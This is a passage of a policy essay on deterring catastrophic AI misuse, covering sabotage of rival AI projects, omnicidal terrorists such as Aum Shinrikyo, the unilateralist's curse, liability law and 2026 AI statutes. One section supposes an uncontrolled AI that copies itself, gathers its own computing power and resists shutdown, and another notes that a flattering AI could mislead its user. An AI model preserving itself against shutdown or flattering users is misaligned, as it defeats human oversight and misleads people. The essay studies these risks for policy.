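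Deterrence also depends on which punishments are available. In the last section, governments could sanction people they couldn't put on trial. In the model, adding a mild punishment like this can weaken deterrence, because an unsure defender may choose it when they would otherwise have used a harsher one. It can also strengthen deterrence by allowing a response where there would have been none. Sanctions are clearly better than nothing against a suspect in a country that won't extradite, but using them against the three friends would be a mistake if prosecutors did so to avoid having to prove a case.

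### Sabotage before the AI is finished

States might avoid the attribution problem by acting before there is any attack to trace. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a scheme based on this idea, in which rival states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which either side could destroy the other even after being attacked.

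Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if a state came close to building superintelligence, its rivals would have a strong reason to stop the project, because that state could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Rivals could interfere with a training run through covert hacking, or bomb the data centre if that failed. A government that expected this would hesitate to try for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough that the major AI powers are already in this situation.

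Sabotage under MAIM is closer to denial than to punishment, because it would stop a rival from finishing its project, whereas nuclear retaliation punishes an attack after it has happened. But the threat of sabotage may not always be credible. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but never did, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

MAIM needs a target that the rival can see. The rival's spies have to discover the project, judge how far it has got and find something worth damaging. The proposed safeguards also depend on visible targets. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on clear steps of escalation, make their data centres more transparent to each other, and build them far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

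None of this would work against people training a model in a spare room. A foreign government would have to find the three friends' project among millions of homes, perhaps within the two weeks that Byrnes imagines for training. If it did, destroying their graphics card would cost the friends about $1,600, and they could have a copy of the model on a memory stick. Bombing the house would kill the neighbours, probably in a friendly country. And if 50,000 developers were training such models, saboteurs who stopped 99 percent of them would still miss 500.

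MAIM could nevertheless affect small developers indirectly. Many would start from a published or stolen model, so slowing the largest projects would also delay the models they could copy. This delay would not affect someone who had discovered a cheap method of their own. States might also respond to the threat of sabotage by hiding their projects or spreading them over many small sites, which would make AI development harder to monitor in general.

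### An AI that nobody controls

The discussion so far has assumed that a person decides whether to attack, but the friends' AI might escape their control and act on its own. Generous and colleagues point out that deterrence requires an opponent who can perceive a threat, weigh the consequences and change course to avoid punishment. They think a highly capable AI outside human control probably wouldn't share the incentives that make deterrence work on people. Sanctions, lawsuits and even physical force might have little effect on an AI that could copy itself and obtain its own computing power and energy. They accept that such an AI may be unlikely in the near term.

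Threats might still work. Generous and colleagues describe the AI as self-preserving, and anything that tries to preserve itself can in principle lose something. If the AI ran on one known cluster of machines, a credible threat to switch it off might influence it. But if it had a thousand copies, destroying nine in ten would leave a hundred, which could make more.

Assuring the AI that it will be safe if it complies may be a bigger obstacle. People would have strong reasons to shut down an uncontrolled AI whether or not it complied, and an AI that understood the threat could probably work this out. People might offer to let a copy run somewhere secure, but the AI would need some way to trust them. Nobody knows how a future system would respond to such an offer.

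Generous and colleagues therefore recommend preparations that don't depend on the AI's response. They want researchers to study rogue AI on a machine disconnected from outside networks, and governments to train teams and position equipment in advance. They also want more secrecy, because developers train AI on public discussions of how to detect and stop it. Generous and colleagues compare this to giving an enemy one's war plans.

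Threats against the developers themselves have to work before the release, because afterwards they may be unable to recall their AI, even if they regret releasing it. The police could still offer them a shorter sentence for explaining how they trained it and where copies might be, which could be more useful than punishing them as harshly as possible.

### Settling for partial deterrence

Siebens and Pytlak think people have given up on cyber deterrence too easily because they compare it with nuclear deterrence, where one failure would be a disaster. They say governments first developed deterrence for law enforcement and still use it mostly for that. Police keep enforcing the law against burglary even though they don't expect to end it. Siebens and Pytlak, whose project Microsoft funded, want governments to treat cyberattacks the same way, by working continuously to reduce the worst behaviour.

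They think a strategy has to begin by choosing which acts to deter, and that a government trying to deter everything will almost certainly fail. The government also needs the will to impose penalties, and they consider a lack of will a bigger problem than technology. Public statements naming attackers could have a cumulative effect by making clear what governments will not accept, but they acknowledge that the countries named so far don't seem to have changed their behaviour much. They suggest that deterrence may need more time and more consistent enforcement.

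Siebens and Pytlak are also sceptical of relying on denial to discourage attackers. An army loses soldiers and equipment in a failed assault, but a hacker loses little and may learn something about the defences. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A capable AI could make those attempts cheaply. Good defences still prevent harm, but they may not discourage anyone from trying.

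Law enforcement is a better comparison for the three friends than the Cold War is. A criminal court doesn't need to know who they are in advance, and no one expects it to deter every offender. This is a good reply to the claim that threats are worthless unless they meet all the classical conditions. It is a weaker reply to Bostrom, because police can learn from a burglary they failed to prevent but might not get the chance after a catastrophe.

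How quickly enforcement reduces the risk also matters. Suppose undeterred developers would cause 0.1 catastrophes a year on average, and steady enforcement lowered that rate by 10 percent each year after the first. Enforcement would reduce the chance of at least one catastrophe over ten years from 63 to 48 percent, but over the first three years only from 26 to 24 percent.

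## People and groups who want mass death

A few people want to kill on a huge scale and don't care whether they are punished. Steady law enforcement reduces burglary because most burglars want to stay out of prison, but it may not deter these people. They are part of what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", and they matter most if one of them could end civilization alone. How much governments should worry about them depends on how many there are, how competent they are, and whether anything can deter them.

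### Four ways a threat can fail

The threat of prison or execution does little to deter people who don't value their own survival. *Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) gives the example of Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold, who killed twelve students and a teacher at Columbine High School in 1999 and then shot themselves. In the inequality p × S > G, their S was close to zero, so the likelihood of punishment made little difference.

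Execution can even appeal to someone who expects a reward after death. In March 1997, 39 members of the Heaven's Gate cult killed themselves, believing they would board a spacecraft travelling behind a comet. They attacked nobody else, but for a violent group with similar beliefs, S would be negative, so a higher chance of execution would encourage an attack. Life in prison might be a better threat because it postpones the reward.

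Some attackers want to provoke retaliation. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo hoped to start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat*. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) discusses how terrorists might trick one nuclear power into attacking another. Retaliation would then cause most of the deaths, so a firmer promise to retaliate would help the attackers.

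An attack that killed nearly everyone would leave almost no one to punish the attacker, so the probability of punishment would fall to almost zero. But most attempts to kill everyone would probably fail, and an attacker who fails can still go to prison.

A government needs to know which of these problems it faces, because the remedies differ. Storing police records where they would survive a disaster might worry an attacker who expects to escape in the chaos, but it would not affect someone who plans to die.

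### Who would press the button?

Torres, a philosopher who studies human extinction, asked what sort of person would press a button that destroyed the world. To cause extinction on purpose, someone must be willing to die and want everyone else to die. This rules out most terrorists and nearly all states. The Irish Republican Army, for example, could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity (Torres, 2016, *Who would destroy the world?*).

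The two 2016 articles together describe six types of agent. In 2018 Torres published a similar list that added hostile extraterrestrials. The table gives a real example of each of the six where one exists. The Palm Springs bombing happened later and is not Torres's example.

| Type | Example | How well the example fits |
|---|---|---|
| Apocalyptic believers | Aum Shinrikyo | They expected to survive the apocalypse themselves |
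| Radical environmentalists | James Lee, who took hostages at the Discovery Channel's building in 2010 | He wanted people to stop having children |
| People with private grievances | Harris and Klebold | They attacked a school |
| People who would end suffering by ending life | The Palm Springs bomber, 2025 | He attacked one clinic |
| Rogue states | North Korea | Its leaders want to survive and rule |
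| Superintelligent AI | None exists yet | Its goals are unknown |

None of the people in the table tried to kill everyone. Torres found no notable group that had wanted both to die and to kill all of humanity. RISE, a small environmentalist group in Chicago in the 1970s, came close. It wanted to kill off humanity, but its members planned to survive and repopulate the Earth.

Torres thinks Harris and Klebold would have pressed the button and that Lee probably would have. Nobody can check these guesses, and pressing a button is much easier than carrying out a real attack, which might take months of work. During that time a person can change their mind, run out of money or attract attention. A capable AI would be dangerous partly because it could make a real attack quicker and easier.

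Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, reassessed the earlier work by separating people's motives from their goals. The goal might be to kill a large part of humanity, destroy civilization, start an apocalyptic war, or cause human extinction. People can share a motive but have different goals. Ted Kaczynski, for example, wanted to end industrial civilization, while some other radical environmentalists want humanity to disappear.

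For deterrence, people's goals matter more than their motives. People who want extinction must accept their own deaths, but people with any of the other three goals may plan to survive, so they have something to lose. They also need somewhere to live afterwards. RISE would have had no use for a weapon that made the Earth uninhabitable, and should have been equally wary of an AI it couldn't control.

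Torres also discusses another approach that Luke Kemp, a researcher on global catastrophes, calls "Agents of Doom". Kemp argues that powerful institutions, such as armed forces and large technology companies, create most of the danger because isolated individuals lack the resources. Torres wants to combine the two approaches. Kemp's argument is convincing as long as a catastrophe takes enormous resources, but a cheap, dangerous AI would weaken it.

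### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025, a 25-year-old man set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. He believed that nobody should create new life, because people cannot consent to being born. This is close to negative utilitarianism, the view that morality consists of reducing suffering. In its extreme form, that view seems to favour ending all life.

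The bomber apparently meant to die, so prison was no threat to him. But federal prosecutors later accused a man who shared his views of sending him chemicals, and a supplier may still fear prison.

According to investigators, the bomber had consulted an AI chat program about explosives. This shows that people with such beliefs will ask AI for help, though he may not have needed it, because people built car bombs long before AI could answer questions. He objected to all new human life but damaged only one building, and the worry is that better AI could narrow the gap between what such people want to do and what they can do.

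### A cult with money and scientists

Aum Shinrikyo had far more resources than the Palm Springs bomber, and there is much better evidence of how it responded to the police. In *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), Danzig, Sageman and colleagues studied the group's weapons programmes, partly by interviewing members in prison. Much of the history below comes from *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* by Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research.

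Shoko Asahara, a nearly blind acupuncturist, founded the group as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and two dozen properties in Japan, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Asahara first predicted an apocalypse that his followers could avert, then one that only they would survive, and finally one that they should bring about. In 1990 the cult spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won hardly any votes. Asahara then ordered his followers to produce a biological weapon.

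The cult spent millions more on weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral research on viruses, and another senior member was a doctor. Even so, its biological attacks appear to have harmed no one. In 1990 members sprayed large amounts of liquid from trucks near the Japanese parliament, an airport and two American naval bases, and nobody noticed.

Aum had more success with sarin, a nerve gas. In June 1994 its members used it in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people and injuring about 140, according to Japan's Ministry of Justice. On 20 March 1995 they released it on subway trains in Tokyo, killing 13 people and injuring more than 6,000.

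There is only weak evidence that Aum wanted to kill everyone, though people often cite it as a group that did. Mark Juergensmeyer, who studies religious violence, interviewed members after the attack and concluded that they expected to survive a nuclear apocalypse and hold power in Japan afterwards. Asahara also looked after himself, and when police found him in May 1995, he was hiding in a secret alcove beside a pile of gold bars (Los Angeles Times, 2001). Although Aum is good evidence about capable groups that want mass death, it is therefore poor evidence about people who want to die along with everyone else.

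### What the police did, and what Aum did next

The police affected Aum's plans at several stages, often without intending to.

| When | What the police did | What Aum did |
|---|---|---|
| 1988–1989 | Did not stop the cult after its first killings | Went on to mass attacks |
| Autumn 1990 | Arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase | Dismantled its weapons facilities |
| 1993 | Took samples after neighbours complained of a smell, but left them untested | Kept trying to make biological weapons |
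| Summer 1994 | Suspected a local man of the Matsumoto attack, but also traced chemical purchases to an Aum front company | Kept working on weapons |
| March 1995 | Prepared to raid Aum's buildings | Attacked the subway |
| March to May 1995 | Arrested more than 300 members | Asahara hid until police found him |

The 1990 arrests probably delayed Aum Shinrikyo the most. The police were investigating a land deal and didn't know that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. But the cult's leaders thought a raid was coming, so they dismantled their facilities and did not resume serious work until 1992, more than a year later.

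Danzig and his co-authors concluded that even occasional or expected police action badly disrupted Aum Shinrikyo's weapons work, although the police were remarkably lax. They wrote in their summary that police pressure can disrupt such work "even if it is not an effective deterrent" (reproduced in Wittes, *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*, 2011). At the study's launch, Danzig called paranoia an important source of disruption (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Aum's leaders had the same goal before and after the arrests, but for a time they were too afraid of discovery to pursue it.

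When the police did nothing, the cult grew bolder. In late 1988 a follower drowned during a ritual, and Asahara had the body burned in secret. In 1989 members killed the dead man's best friend, who was trying to leave, and later killed a lawyer for members' families, along with his wife and baby son. Bleek thinks a firm response to such early crimes may make later, worse ones less likely.

The police also missed chances after the Matsumoto attack. Investigators traced chemical purchases to an Aum front company within about a month, according to the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan. But they had fixated on a local resident, according to *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?* Japan also had no law against making poison gas, so the police could not prosecute Aum for it. On 1 January 1995 a national newspaper reported sarin residue near one of the cult's buildings, and Aum learned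 from the report that it was under suspicion.

### The raid that hastened the attack

Asahara learned on 18 March that a raid was likely, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*. The court that convicted him found that he and his aides planned the subway attack in a limousine that day, expecting it to thwart the raid (The Japan Times, *Tokyo subway gas attack*, 2004). Prosecutors had described the attack as a diversion meant to throw Tokyo into confusion (Los Angeles Times, *Japan Prosecutors Begin Laying Out Case Against Guru*), and the Ministry of Justice gives the same motive in *Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*.

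These accounts may not be independent, since they probably rest on much of the same testimony. But they agree and the timing fits, so the expected raid very likely hastened the attack.

Deterrence fails in this situation even if the attacker fears prison, because he also risks prison by doing nothing. Suppose Asahara thought he had a 90 percent chance of punishment if he waited for the raid (q) and an 80 percent chance if he attacked and threw the police into confusion (p). Then p − q in the condition (p − q) × S > G is minus 10 percentage points, so a heavier punishment (S) gives him more reason to attack.

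Raiding Aum may still have been better than leaving it alone. The cult reportedly planned to spray sarin from a helicopter in late 1995, so the raid may have replaced a larger, better prepared attack with a hurried one, though the helicopter plan might also have failed, as many of Aum's plans did. Police should probably keep a planned raid secret from a group that may already have a weapon, and move quickly once they suspect that the group knows.

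The same problem could arise with AI. If the three friends had a dangerous model and read in the news that police were about to search homes like theirs, they might release it before anyone could seize it. They could send a copy in minutes, so the police would have even less time than they had in Tokyo.

### How many are there, and how able?

Kallenborn and Ackerman, who study terrorism, think at least a handful of the world's eight billion people almost certainly want to exterminate humanity. Bostrom's guess at the number of people whom threats can't deter is much larger, but it also includes people with less extreme aims. Nobody has measured either number.

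Religious belief is a poor guide to who wants mass death. Torres cites a 2010 poll in which 41 percent of Americans said that Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050. Nearly all of these people are peaceful, and investigating everyone who expects the end of the world would mean investigating tens of millions of people in the United States alone.

Groups that want to end the world should be much rarer than individuals who do, because their members have to agree. Friendship, romance or a love of danger can draw people into ordinary terrorism, but Kallenborn and Ackerman doubt that these would lead many to accept the death of everyone. They think a group would need a shared ideology, and they see only three plausible ones: that the world must end so that a better one can begin, that humanity must be eliminated to protect nature, or that ending life is the only way to end suffering.

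If one person in a million wanted extinction, and one of them looked for partners by approaching strangers at random, finding four would take about four million conversations, and most of those strangers would presumably be alarmed. Real groups form more easily because people with rare beliefs can meet online and leaders can change what their followers believe. Aum's inner circle went from hiding a death to killing individuals and then to mass attacks, and each crime made the next one easier.

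Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that the chance of terrorists causing existential harm, meaning human extinction or a global collapse of civilization, is "extremely low, at least in the near to medium term", but not zero. A direct attack would require far more expertise and resources than a typical terrorist group has, even with a state's support. They also describe two indirect routes that would require less skill but would work only in unusual circumstances. Terrorists could sabotage a measure that protects humanity, for example by removing the safeguards from a superintelligent AI. Or a smaller attack could cause governments to overreact, perhaps by rushing out an unsafe AI to hunt the attackers.

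Aum's record supports their scepticism about skill. Danzig said that growing bacteria takes hands-on experience, which the cult's lead biologist lacked because he had trained on viruses. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* suggests that cults may be especially bad at such work, because a paranoid and fantasy-prone atmosphere damages scientific judgement. Aum's members, for example, looked into earthquake machines and giant mirrors in space.

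### If AI supplies the skill

Kallenborn and Ackerman acknowledged in 2023 that AI might considerably lower the barriers to attacks meant to cause mass death. Terrorists' lack of skill, their need for an organisation and the difficulty of keeping a secret have all made such attacks less likely, and AI would affect each of these barriers differently.

An AI can supply written knowledge and explain why an attempt failed, but it can't give someone manual skill or a working laboratory. AI should therefore lower the skill barrier most for attacks carried out entirely on computers, where it can do the work itself. It is unclear whether such an attack could kill most of humanity without robots, laboratories or people to carry out its physical steps.

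The need for an organisation looks weaker as a safeguard. Much of Kallenborn and Ackerman's reassurance comes from how hard it is to gather several people who all want the world to end, but someone who can get an AI to do the work doesn't have to persuade anybody. Aum's leaders kept the weapons work among themselves for secrecy and so lost access to other people's skills, a problem AI would also solve. But they also exaggerated their progress to please Asahara, and an AI that flatters its user might mislead a lone attacker in the same way.

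AI makes secrecy easier in some respects. Fox News' *Study* quotes Danzig and colleagues' observation that terrorists need time for trial and error, which carries risk. If each trial had an independent 5 percent chance of attracting the police, someone who needed 20 trials would have a 64 percent chance of attracting them at least once, while someone whose AI reduced the number to five would have a 23 percent chance. Running the model privately would also keep AI companies from seeing the work.

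In a 2020 model, Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson treated a biological attack as a chain of steps that must all succeed, and found that a few well-resourced actors could pose more risk than many weak ones. Suppose an attack has six steps, and a thousand loners each have a 10 percent chance at every step, while ten strong groups each have a 50 percent chance. The probability that at least one loner succeeds is then 0.1 percent, compared with about 15 percent for at least one group.

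Suppose that AI raises the loners' chance to 50 percent at three of the six steps and leaves the groups as they were. The probability that at least one loner succeeds rises from 0.1 percent to about 12 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a low estimate based on past terrorism could quickly become outdated. They also show that keeping even a few steps difficult is worthwhile, because at least one loner would almost certainly succeed if AI raised their chance to 50 percent at all six.

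For now, Kallenborn and Ackerman's conclusion still seems reasonable for attacks that need a laboratory. It is weaker for attacks an AI could carry out by itself, because their argument relies heavily on how few people have the skill.

### Followers who want to leave

Threats may deter the helpers of a leader who wants mass death even if they can't deter the leader, as Davis and Jenkins argued about al-Qaeda. Aum is a discouraging example, though, because about a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the attacks themselves, and ordinary members often didn't know what they were helping to produce. The leaders persuaded, isolated or killed those who objected, and Danzig and colleagues found no evident resistance to the move from conventional weapons to chemical and biological ones.

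The threat of punishment may even have held the inner circle together. Members who had taken part in a murder found it hard to leave, partly because they had become criminals. A credible promise of leniency for anyone who reported a planned attack might have achieved more than another threat. Such a promise would have to cover serious past crimes, which victims' families would find very hard to accept.

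A cult that stops people from leaving also risks drawing police attention. In February 1995 Aum's members abducted the brother of a follower, apparently to get money from him, and the police learned of the cult's involvement in March, shortly before they planned their raid. But resistance from followers can also lead to mass killing. In Uganda, the Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God killed 778 people after a prophecy failed and members grew restless.

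### The fear of failure

Fear of failure could deter people who don't fear punishment, especially if they expect to die in the attempt and so have only one chance. The evidence from Aum is mixed. Accidents and repeated failures did not make its leaders give up, but failure did change their methods. Asahara decided that American warnings about biological weapons were a trick to make groups like his waste their time, and the cult turned increasingly to chemical weapons.

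Fear of being traced also made Aum less capable. Its members chose not to order bacteria from legitimate collections, presumably because investigators could have traced the order to them after an attack. They relied on worse sources and seem never to have obtained a dangerous strain. Legitimate suppliers' records therefore probably hindered Aum without anyone having to catch a buyer.

Good defences make the threat of punishment a stronger deterrent for attackers who still care about prison. Suppose a successful attack leaves nobody to punish the attacker, while a failed one brings a 50 percent chance of punishment. If the attack has a 10 percent chance of success, the attacker goes ahead only if success matters to them more than 4.5 times as much as avoiding punishment. If defences cut the chance of success to 1 percent, the attacker is more likely to face the same punishment, and success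 must matter more than 49.5 times as much.

This helps with a group like Aum, whose leader wanted to live, but not with someone for whom S is zero. Such a person might still wait for a better opportunity instead of dying for nothing, which would give the police more time to find them. But they would have less reason to wait if an AI made repeated attempts easy.

### Evidence that would narrow the estimate

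Researchers would learn very little by asking people whether they would destroy the world. If one person in a million wanted to, a survey would need about three million respondents to have a 95 percent chance of including even one of them. If one in a thousand respondents answered yes as a joke, the survey would also produce about 3,000 false positives.

Police files would be more useful. Researchers could collect every known plot to cause mass death, including those that never became public, and record how far each one got and what stopped it. They would learn how often plots ended because of a lack of skill, a frightened helper, an arrest or a change of heart. But even if a complete search of thirty years of files found no serious attempt to cause human extinction, the true rate could still be as high as one attempt every ten years.

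Interviews with captured attackers are another neglected source. Apparently nobody had questioned Aum's key members in detail about the biological programme until Danzig's team visited them, because the Japanese authorities cared more about the sarin. Japan executed Asahara and twelve of his followers in 2018, so researchers can no longer interview them. Governments could let researchers interview similar prisoners soon after conviction to ask whether they ever delayed an attack and what they were afraid of.

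AI companies could count how many users ask for help with mass killing, and how many keep trying after a refusal. They would have to separate would-be attackers from novelists, researchers and people joking, and they would miss anyone using a private model. But the trend would be informative even if the total was wrong.

The effect of AI on skill is the easiest part to test. Researchers could give lone beginners and small teams harmless projects that require similar planning and persistence, and let half of each group use an AI. If beginners with an AI did as well as teams of five without one, governments could no longer rely on how hard it is to find five people who want the world to end.

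## Developers who believe their AI is safe, and laws against building it

Most people who build AI don't want to hurt anyone, and some developers of dangerous AI will feel sure that they won't. The three friends, for example, might think of their model as a clever toy or expect it to cure diseases. Either way, they would assume that a law against causing a disaster didn't concern them.

The inequality p × S > G needs another term for such people. If the law punishes only harm, the threat also depends on how likely the developer thinks harm is. Let h be the developer's own estimate of that chance, and p the chance of punishment if harm happens. The threat then deters only if

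h × p × S > G.

The careless experimenter in the earlier example put h, the chance of harm, at one in a thousand. If the real chance is 5 percent, the expected penalty looks fifty times smaller to them than to someone who judges the danger correctly. If they put the chance at zero, no punishment for harm can deter them.

A developer who believes in their mission may accept that the project could fail, but expect to escape punishment if it succeeds. They may think that no jury would convict the person who cured cancer, or that their AI will be powerful enough to protect them. If s is the developer's estimate of the chance of success, the expected penalty is (1 − s) × p × S. Someone who is 90 percent sure of success and expects a 20 percent chance of punishment after a failure sees only a 2 percent chance of punishment overall. The police can still threaten to arrest such a developer before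 the project is finished, but only if building the AI is itself a crime.

### Researchers who publish in good faith

Byrnes thinks researchers who experiment with small models and publish their methods are the most likely to discover general AI. Nearly everyone he can think of who does the most dangerous work of this kind presents it as helpful for safety, using words such as "controllability" and "robustness". He thinks they are generally sincere but mistaken, and expects them to convince their colleagues and government regulators too. Campaigns against language models may help these researchers, who can say they don't like language models either.

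This is one researcher's impression of his field, and nobody has surveyed the people he describes. But if he is right about the technology, the mistake would be easy to make. He expects the new kind of AI to look unimpressive until two years or less before it becomes superintelligent, and he doesn't rule out that it could go from one to the other in a single training run. An experimenter whose last ten models did nothing remarkable would have reason to think the eleventh was harmless. Testing might not correct the error, because such an AI would keep learning afterward and could become able to do things it had failed to do in the test. If AI improves gradually instead, as most of the field expects, developers should get more warning.

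Guest and colleagues warn that work on alignment (getting an AI to act as its developer intends) may give people a false sense of security about a particular system or about AI in general.

### The most optimistic person decides

Even if nearly every developer judges the danger correctly, one who doesn't may be enough for a dangerous AI to be built. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models this problem. In the model, each person estimates the value of a step that any of them could take alone, the estimates contain random errors, and anyone whose estimate is positive goes ahead. The more people there are, the more likely it is that at least one of them takes a harmful step by mistake.

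One example is Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The chance that at least one of N people goes ahead is

1 − F(−V)^N,

where V is the true value of the step and F(x) is the chance that one person's error is below x. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1. One person acting alone has a 16 percent chance of going ahead by mistake. With four people, the chance that somebody does is about 50 percent, and with twenty it is 97 percent.

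If 50,000 developers could each release a dangerous AI, the chance that at least one would do so would still be about even when the true value was −4.2. Each developer would make so large an error only about once in 72,000 attempts. This assumes that their errors are independent. Developers who read the same papers may make the same mistakes, in which case their number matters less.

A developer can correct for the curse without talking to anyone by asking what the step would be worth if everyone else had considered it and refused, because their own decision matters only in that case. In one of the paper's examples, a person who shares the decision with one other should go ahead only if their own estimate is above 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to about 1. But a developer has to know roughly how many others there are, and people who decide against a dangerous project rarely announce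 it. Discussing the project with others could help, but it could also spread the idea.

A penalty for release means that everyone must expect more benefit from the AI before releasing it, including people who have never heard of the unilateralist's curse. If the expected penalty offsets one unit of value for each of the four people, the chance that somebody releases the AI falls from 50 percent to 9 percent. With 50,000 developers, the penalty would have to offset about 3.6 units to get the chance that low. It would also have to apply to the release itself, whether or not harm follows, because the people most likely to go ahead are those who expect no harm.

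Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should be less willing to act alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that the historical record doesn't support the principle, and says that Bostrom and his co-authors concede this. The objection is serious if the principle is meant to apply generally, since inventors and whistleblowers often act against the majority's wishes. It is less convincing for an AI that could cause an irreversible catastrophe, because the historical record includes only mistakes that civilization survived.

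### Harm larger than the developer's savings

Courts can make people pay for accidents they never intended. This seems to suit careless experimenters better than prison does, but it works badly on people without much money. A developer worth $100,000 who risks causing $1 billion in harm faces the same maximum payment as one who risks causing $100,000. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analysed this problem, which affects small developers as well as the publishers of open-weight models.

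Suppose a safety measure would cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, saving society $9 million on average. Under strict liability, which makes developers pay even if they were careful, the measure would save a developer with $100,000 in assets only $900 on average. Under a negligence rule, a developer who takes reasonable care owes nothing, so the measure would save the same developer the full expected payment of $1,000. Shavell found that negligence generally gives people with few assets a stronger reason to be careful, but here neither rule gives the developer a reason to spend more than about $1,000 on the measure.

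Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, applies the same reasoning to large companies. A company worth less than $1 trillion might choose between a model release that risks $1 trillion of damage and a more profitable one that risks $5 trillion. If the chance of disaster is the same, strict liability gives it no reason to prefer the safer release, because either disaster would bankrupt it.

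Making an AI safer can increase the danger to the public. Suppose a developer with $100,000 to lose expects to gain $20,000 from releasing a model. If the chance of disaster is 30 percent, the developer expects to lose $30,000 and keeps the model private. A new safety technique cuts the chance to 10 percent, so the expected loss falls to $10,000 and the developer releases the model. Everyone else then faces a 10 percent chance of a $1 billion disaster. Guest and colleagues call this the "dangerous valley", where a system is safe enough for its developer to deploy but not safe enough for society.

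These examples assume that the victims know whom to sue. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* compares people who can't pay with people who never reach court. Someone who reaches court one time in ten pays a tenth of the harm on average, so they still save money by causing less of it. Someone whom the damages would bankrupt anyway may save nothing by causing less harm. The standard remedy when people escape court is punitive damages, which would multiply the payment by ten in the one-in-ten example, but higher damages don't affect someone who couldn't pay the original amount.

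Anonymity and limited assets both reduce the damages a developer can expect to pay. A developer worth $100,000 with a 1 percent chance of ending up in court would expect to pay no more than $1,000 after causing a $1 billion disaster.

### Paying for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants courts to make AI companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he proposes punitive damages when an AI causes a smaller harm that could have been far worse. Suppose an AI steals $50,000 before its owner stops it, and a court finds that the same fault had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. The court could add $100 million in punitive damages, which is the $1 trillion loss multiplied by its probability.

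Weil would also apply strict liability to advanced AI. In Noema, he compares building it to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make these changes, partly because punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness.

A large company would care about an extra $100 million, but a developer worth $100,000 would already be close to bankruptcy after repaying the $50,000 and paying the legal costs. Investigators would also have to trace the theft to an unknown person, and they usually put much less effort into minor thefts than into disasters. Weil acknowledges that his framework wouldn't work well if the people making decisions expected few warning shots. That would be the case if AI became dangerous as suddenly as Byrnes predicts.

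Weil also wants compulsory insurance that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities. Insurance addresses over-optimism better than damages do, because an insurer can refuse to cover a developer who underrates the risk. Developers could keep applying until they found an over-optimistic insurer, much as they could look for the least careful cloud company. But an insurer has more reason than the developer to check the risk, because it risks its own money.

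A fair premium for a 1 percent chance of a $1 billion accident would be $10 million, a hundred times what the small developer owns. Compulsory insurance would therefore amount to a ban. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warned that such requirements can wrongly exclude people with few assets. Authorities also can't enforce them against a developer who never applies for insurance unless somebody discovers the project.

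Ramakrishnan adds that the prospect of being sued may discourage companies from investigating and disclosing the dangers of their own models. A small developer has the same incentive, because a written risk assessment could become evidence against them, and if they never looked for danger, they can say they didn't know about it. Ramakrishnan concludes that governments need rules that apply before anyone gets hurt.

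Shavell's suggestions include criminal punishment. The fear of prison can influence people who have no money to lose, though he notes that such punishment is costly for society.

### What the law threatens in late 2026

The three friends face almost no penalties under the main laws on advanced AI. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and applies its fines of up to $1 million per violation only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also has a $500 million revenue threshold. So does Illinois's SB 315, according to a July 2026 article by Morrison Foerster.

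The European Union's AI Act has no such revenue limit. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. European Commission guidelines use 10^23 operations as a rough minimum for a model to count as general-purpose. A provider that breaks the rules for general-purpose models can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

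Ten H100s running for two weeks at the efficiency of Grok 4's training run would perform about 7 × 10^21 operations. That is less than a tenth of the EU's lower figure and about 1/15,000 of California's. A developer with a dangerous new method could therefore stay well below all these thresholds.

California counts the computation used to train the original model when deciding who is a frontier developer, so someone who modifies a very large open-weight model could qualify. A developer with no revenue would still escape the fines. Under the EU guidelines, a person who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computation, which few small developers could afford.

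Lawmakers had good reason to set these thresholds, because the laws mostly require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, which would be a heavy burden for a student and of little use to the public. But the thresholds also mean that these laws don't deter small developers from training or publishing a dangerous model.

### What ordinary criminal law covers

General criminal laws have no revenue threshold. Liability under them mostly depends on what the offender did to someone else's property, or on what the offender knew and intended.

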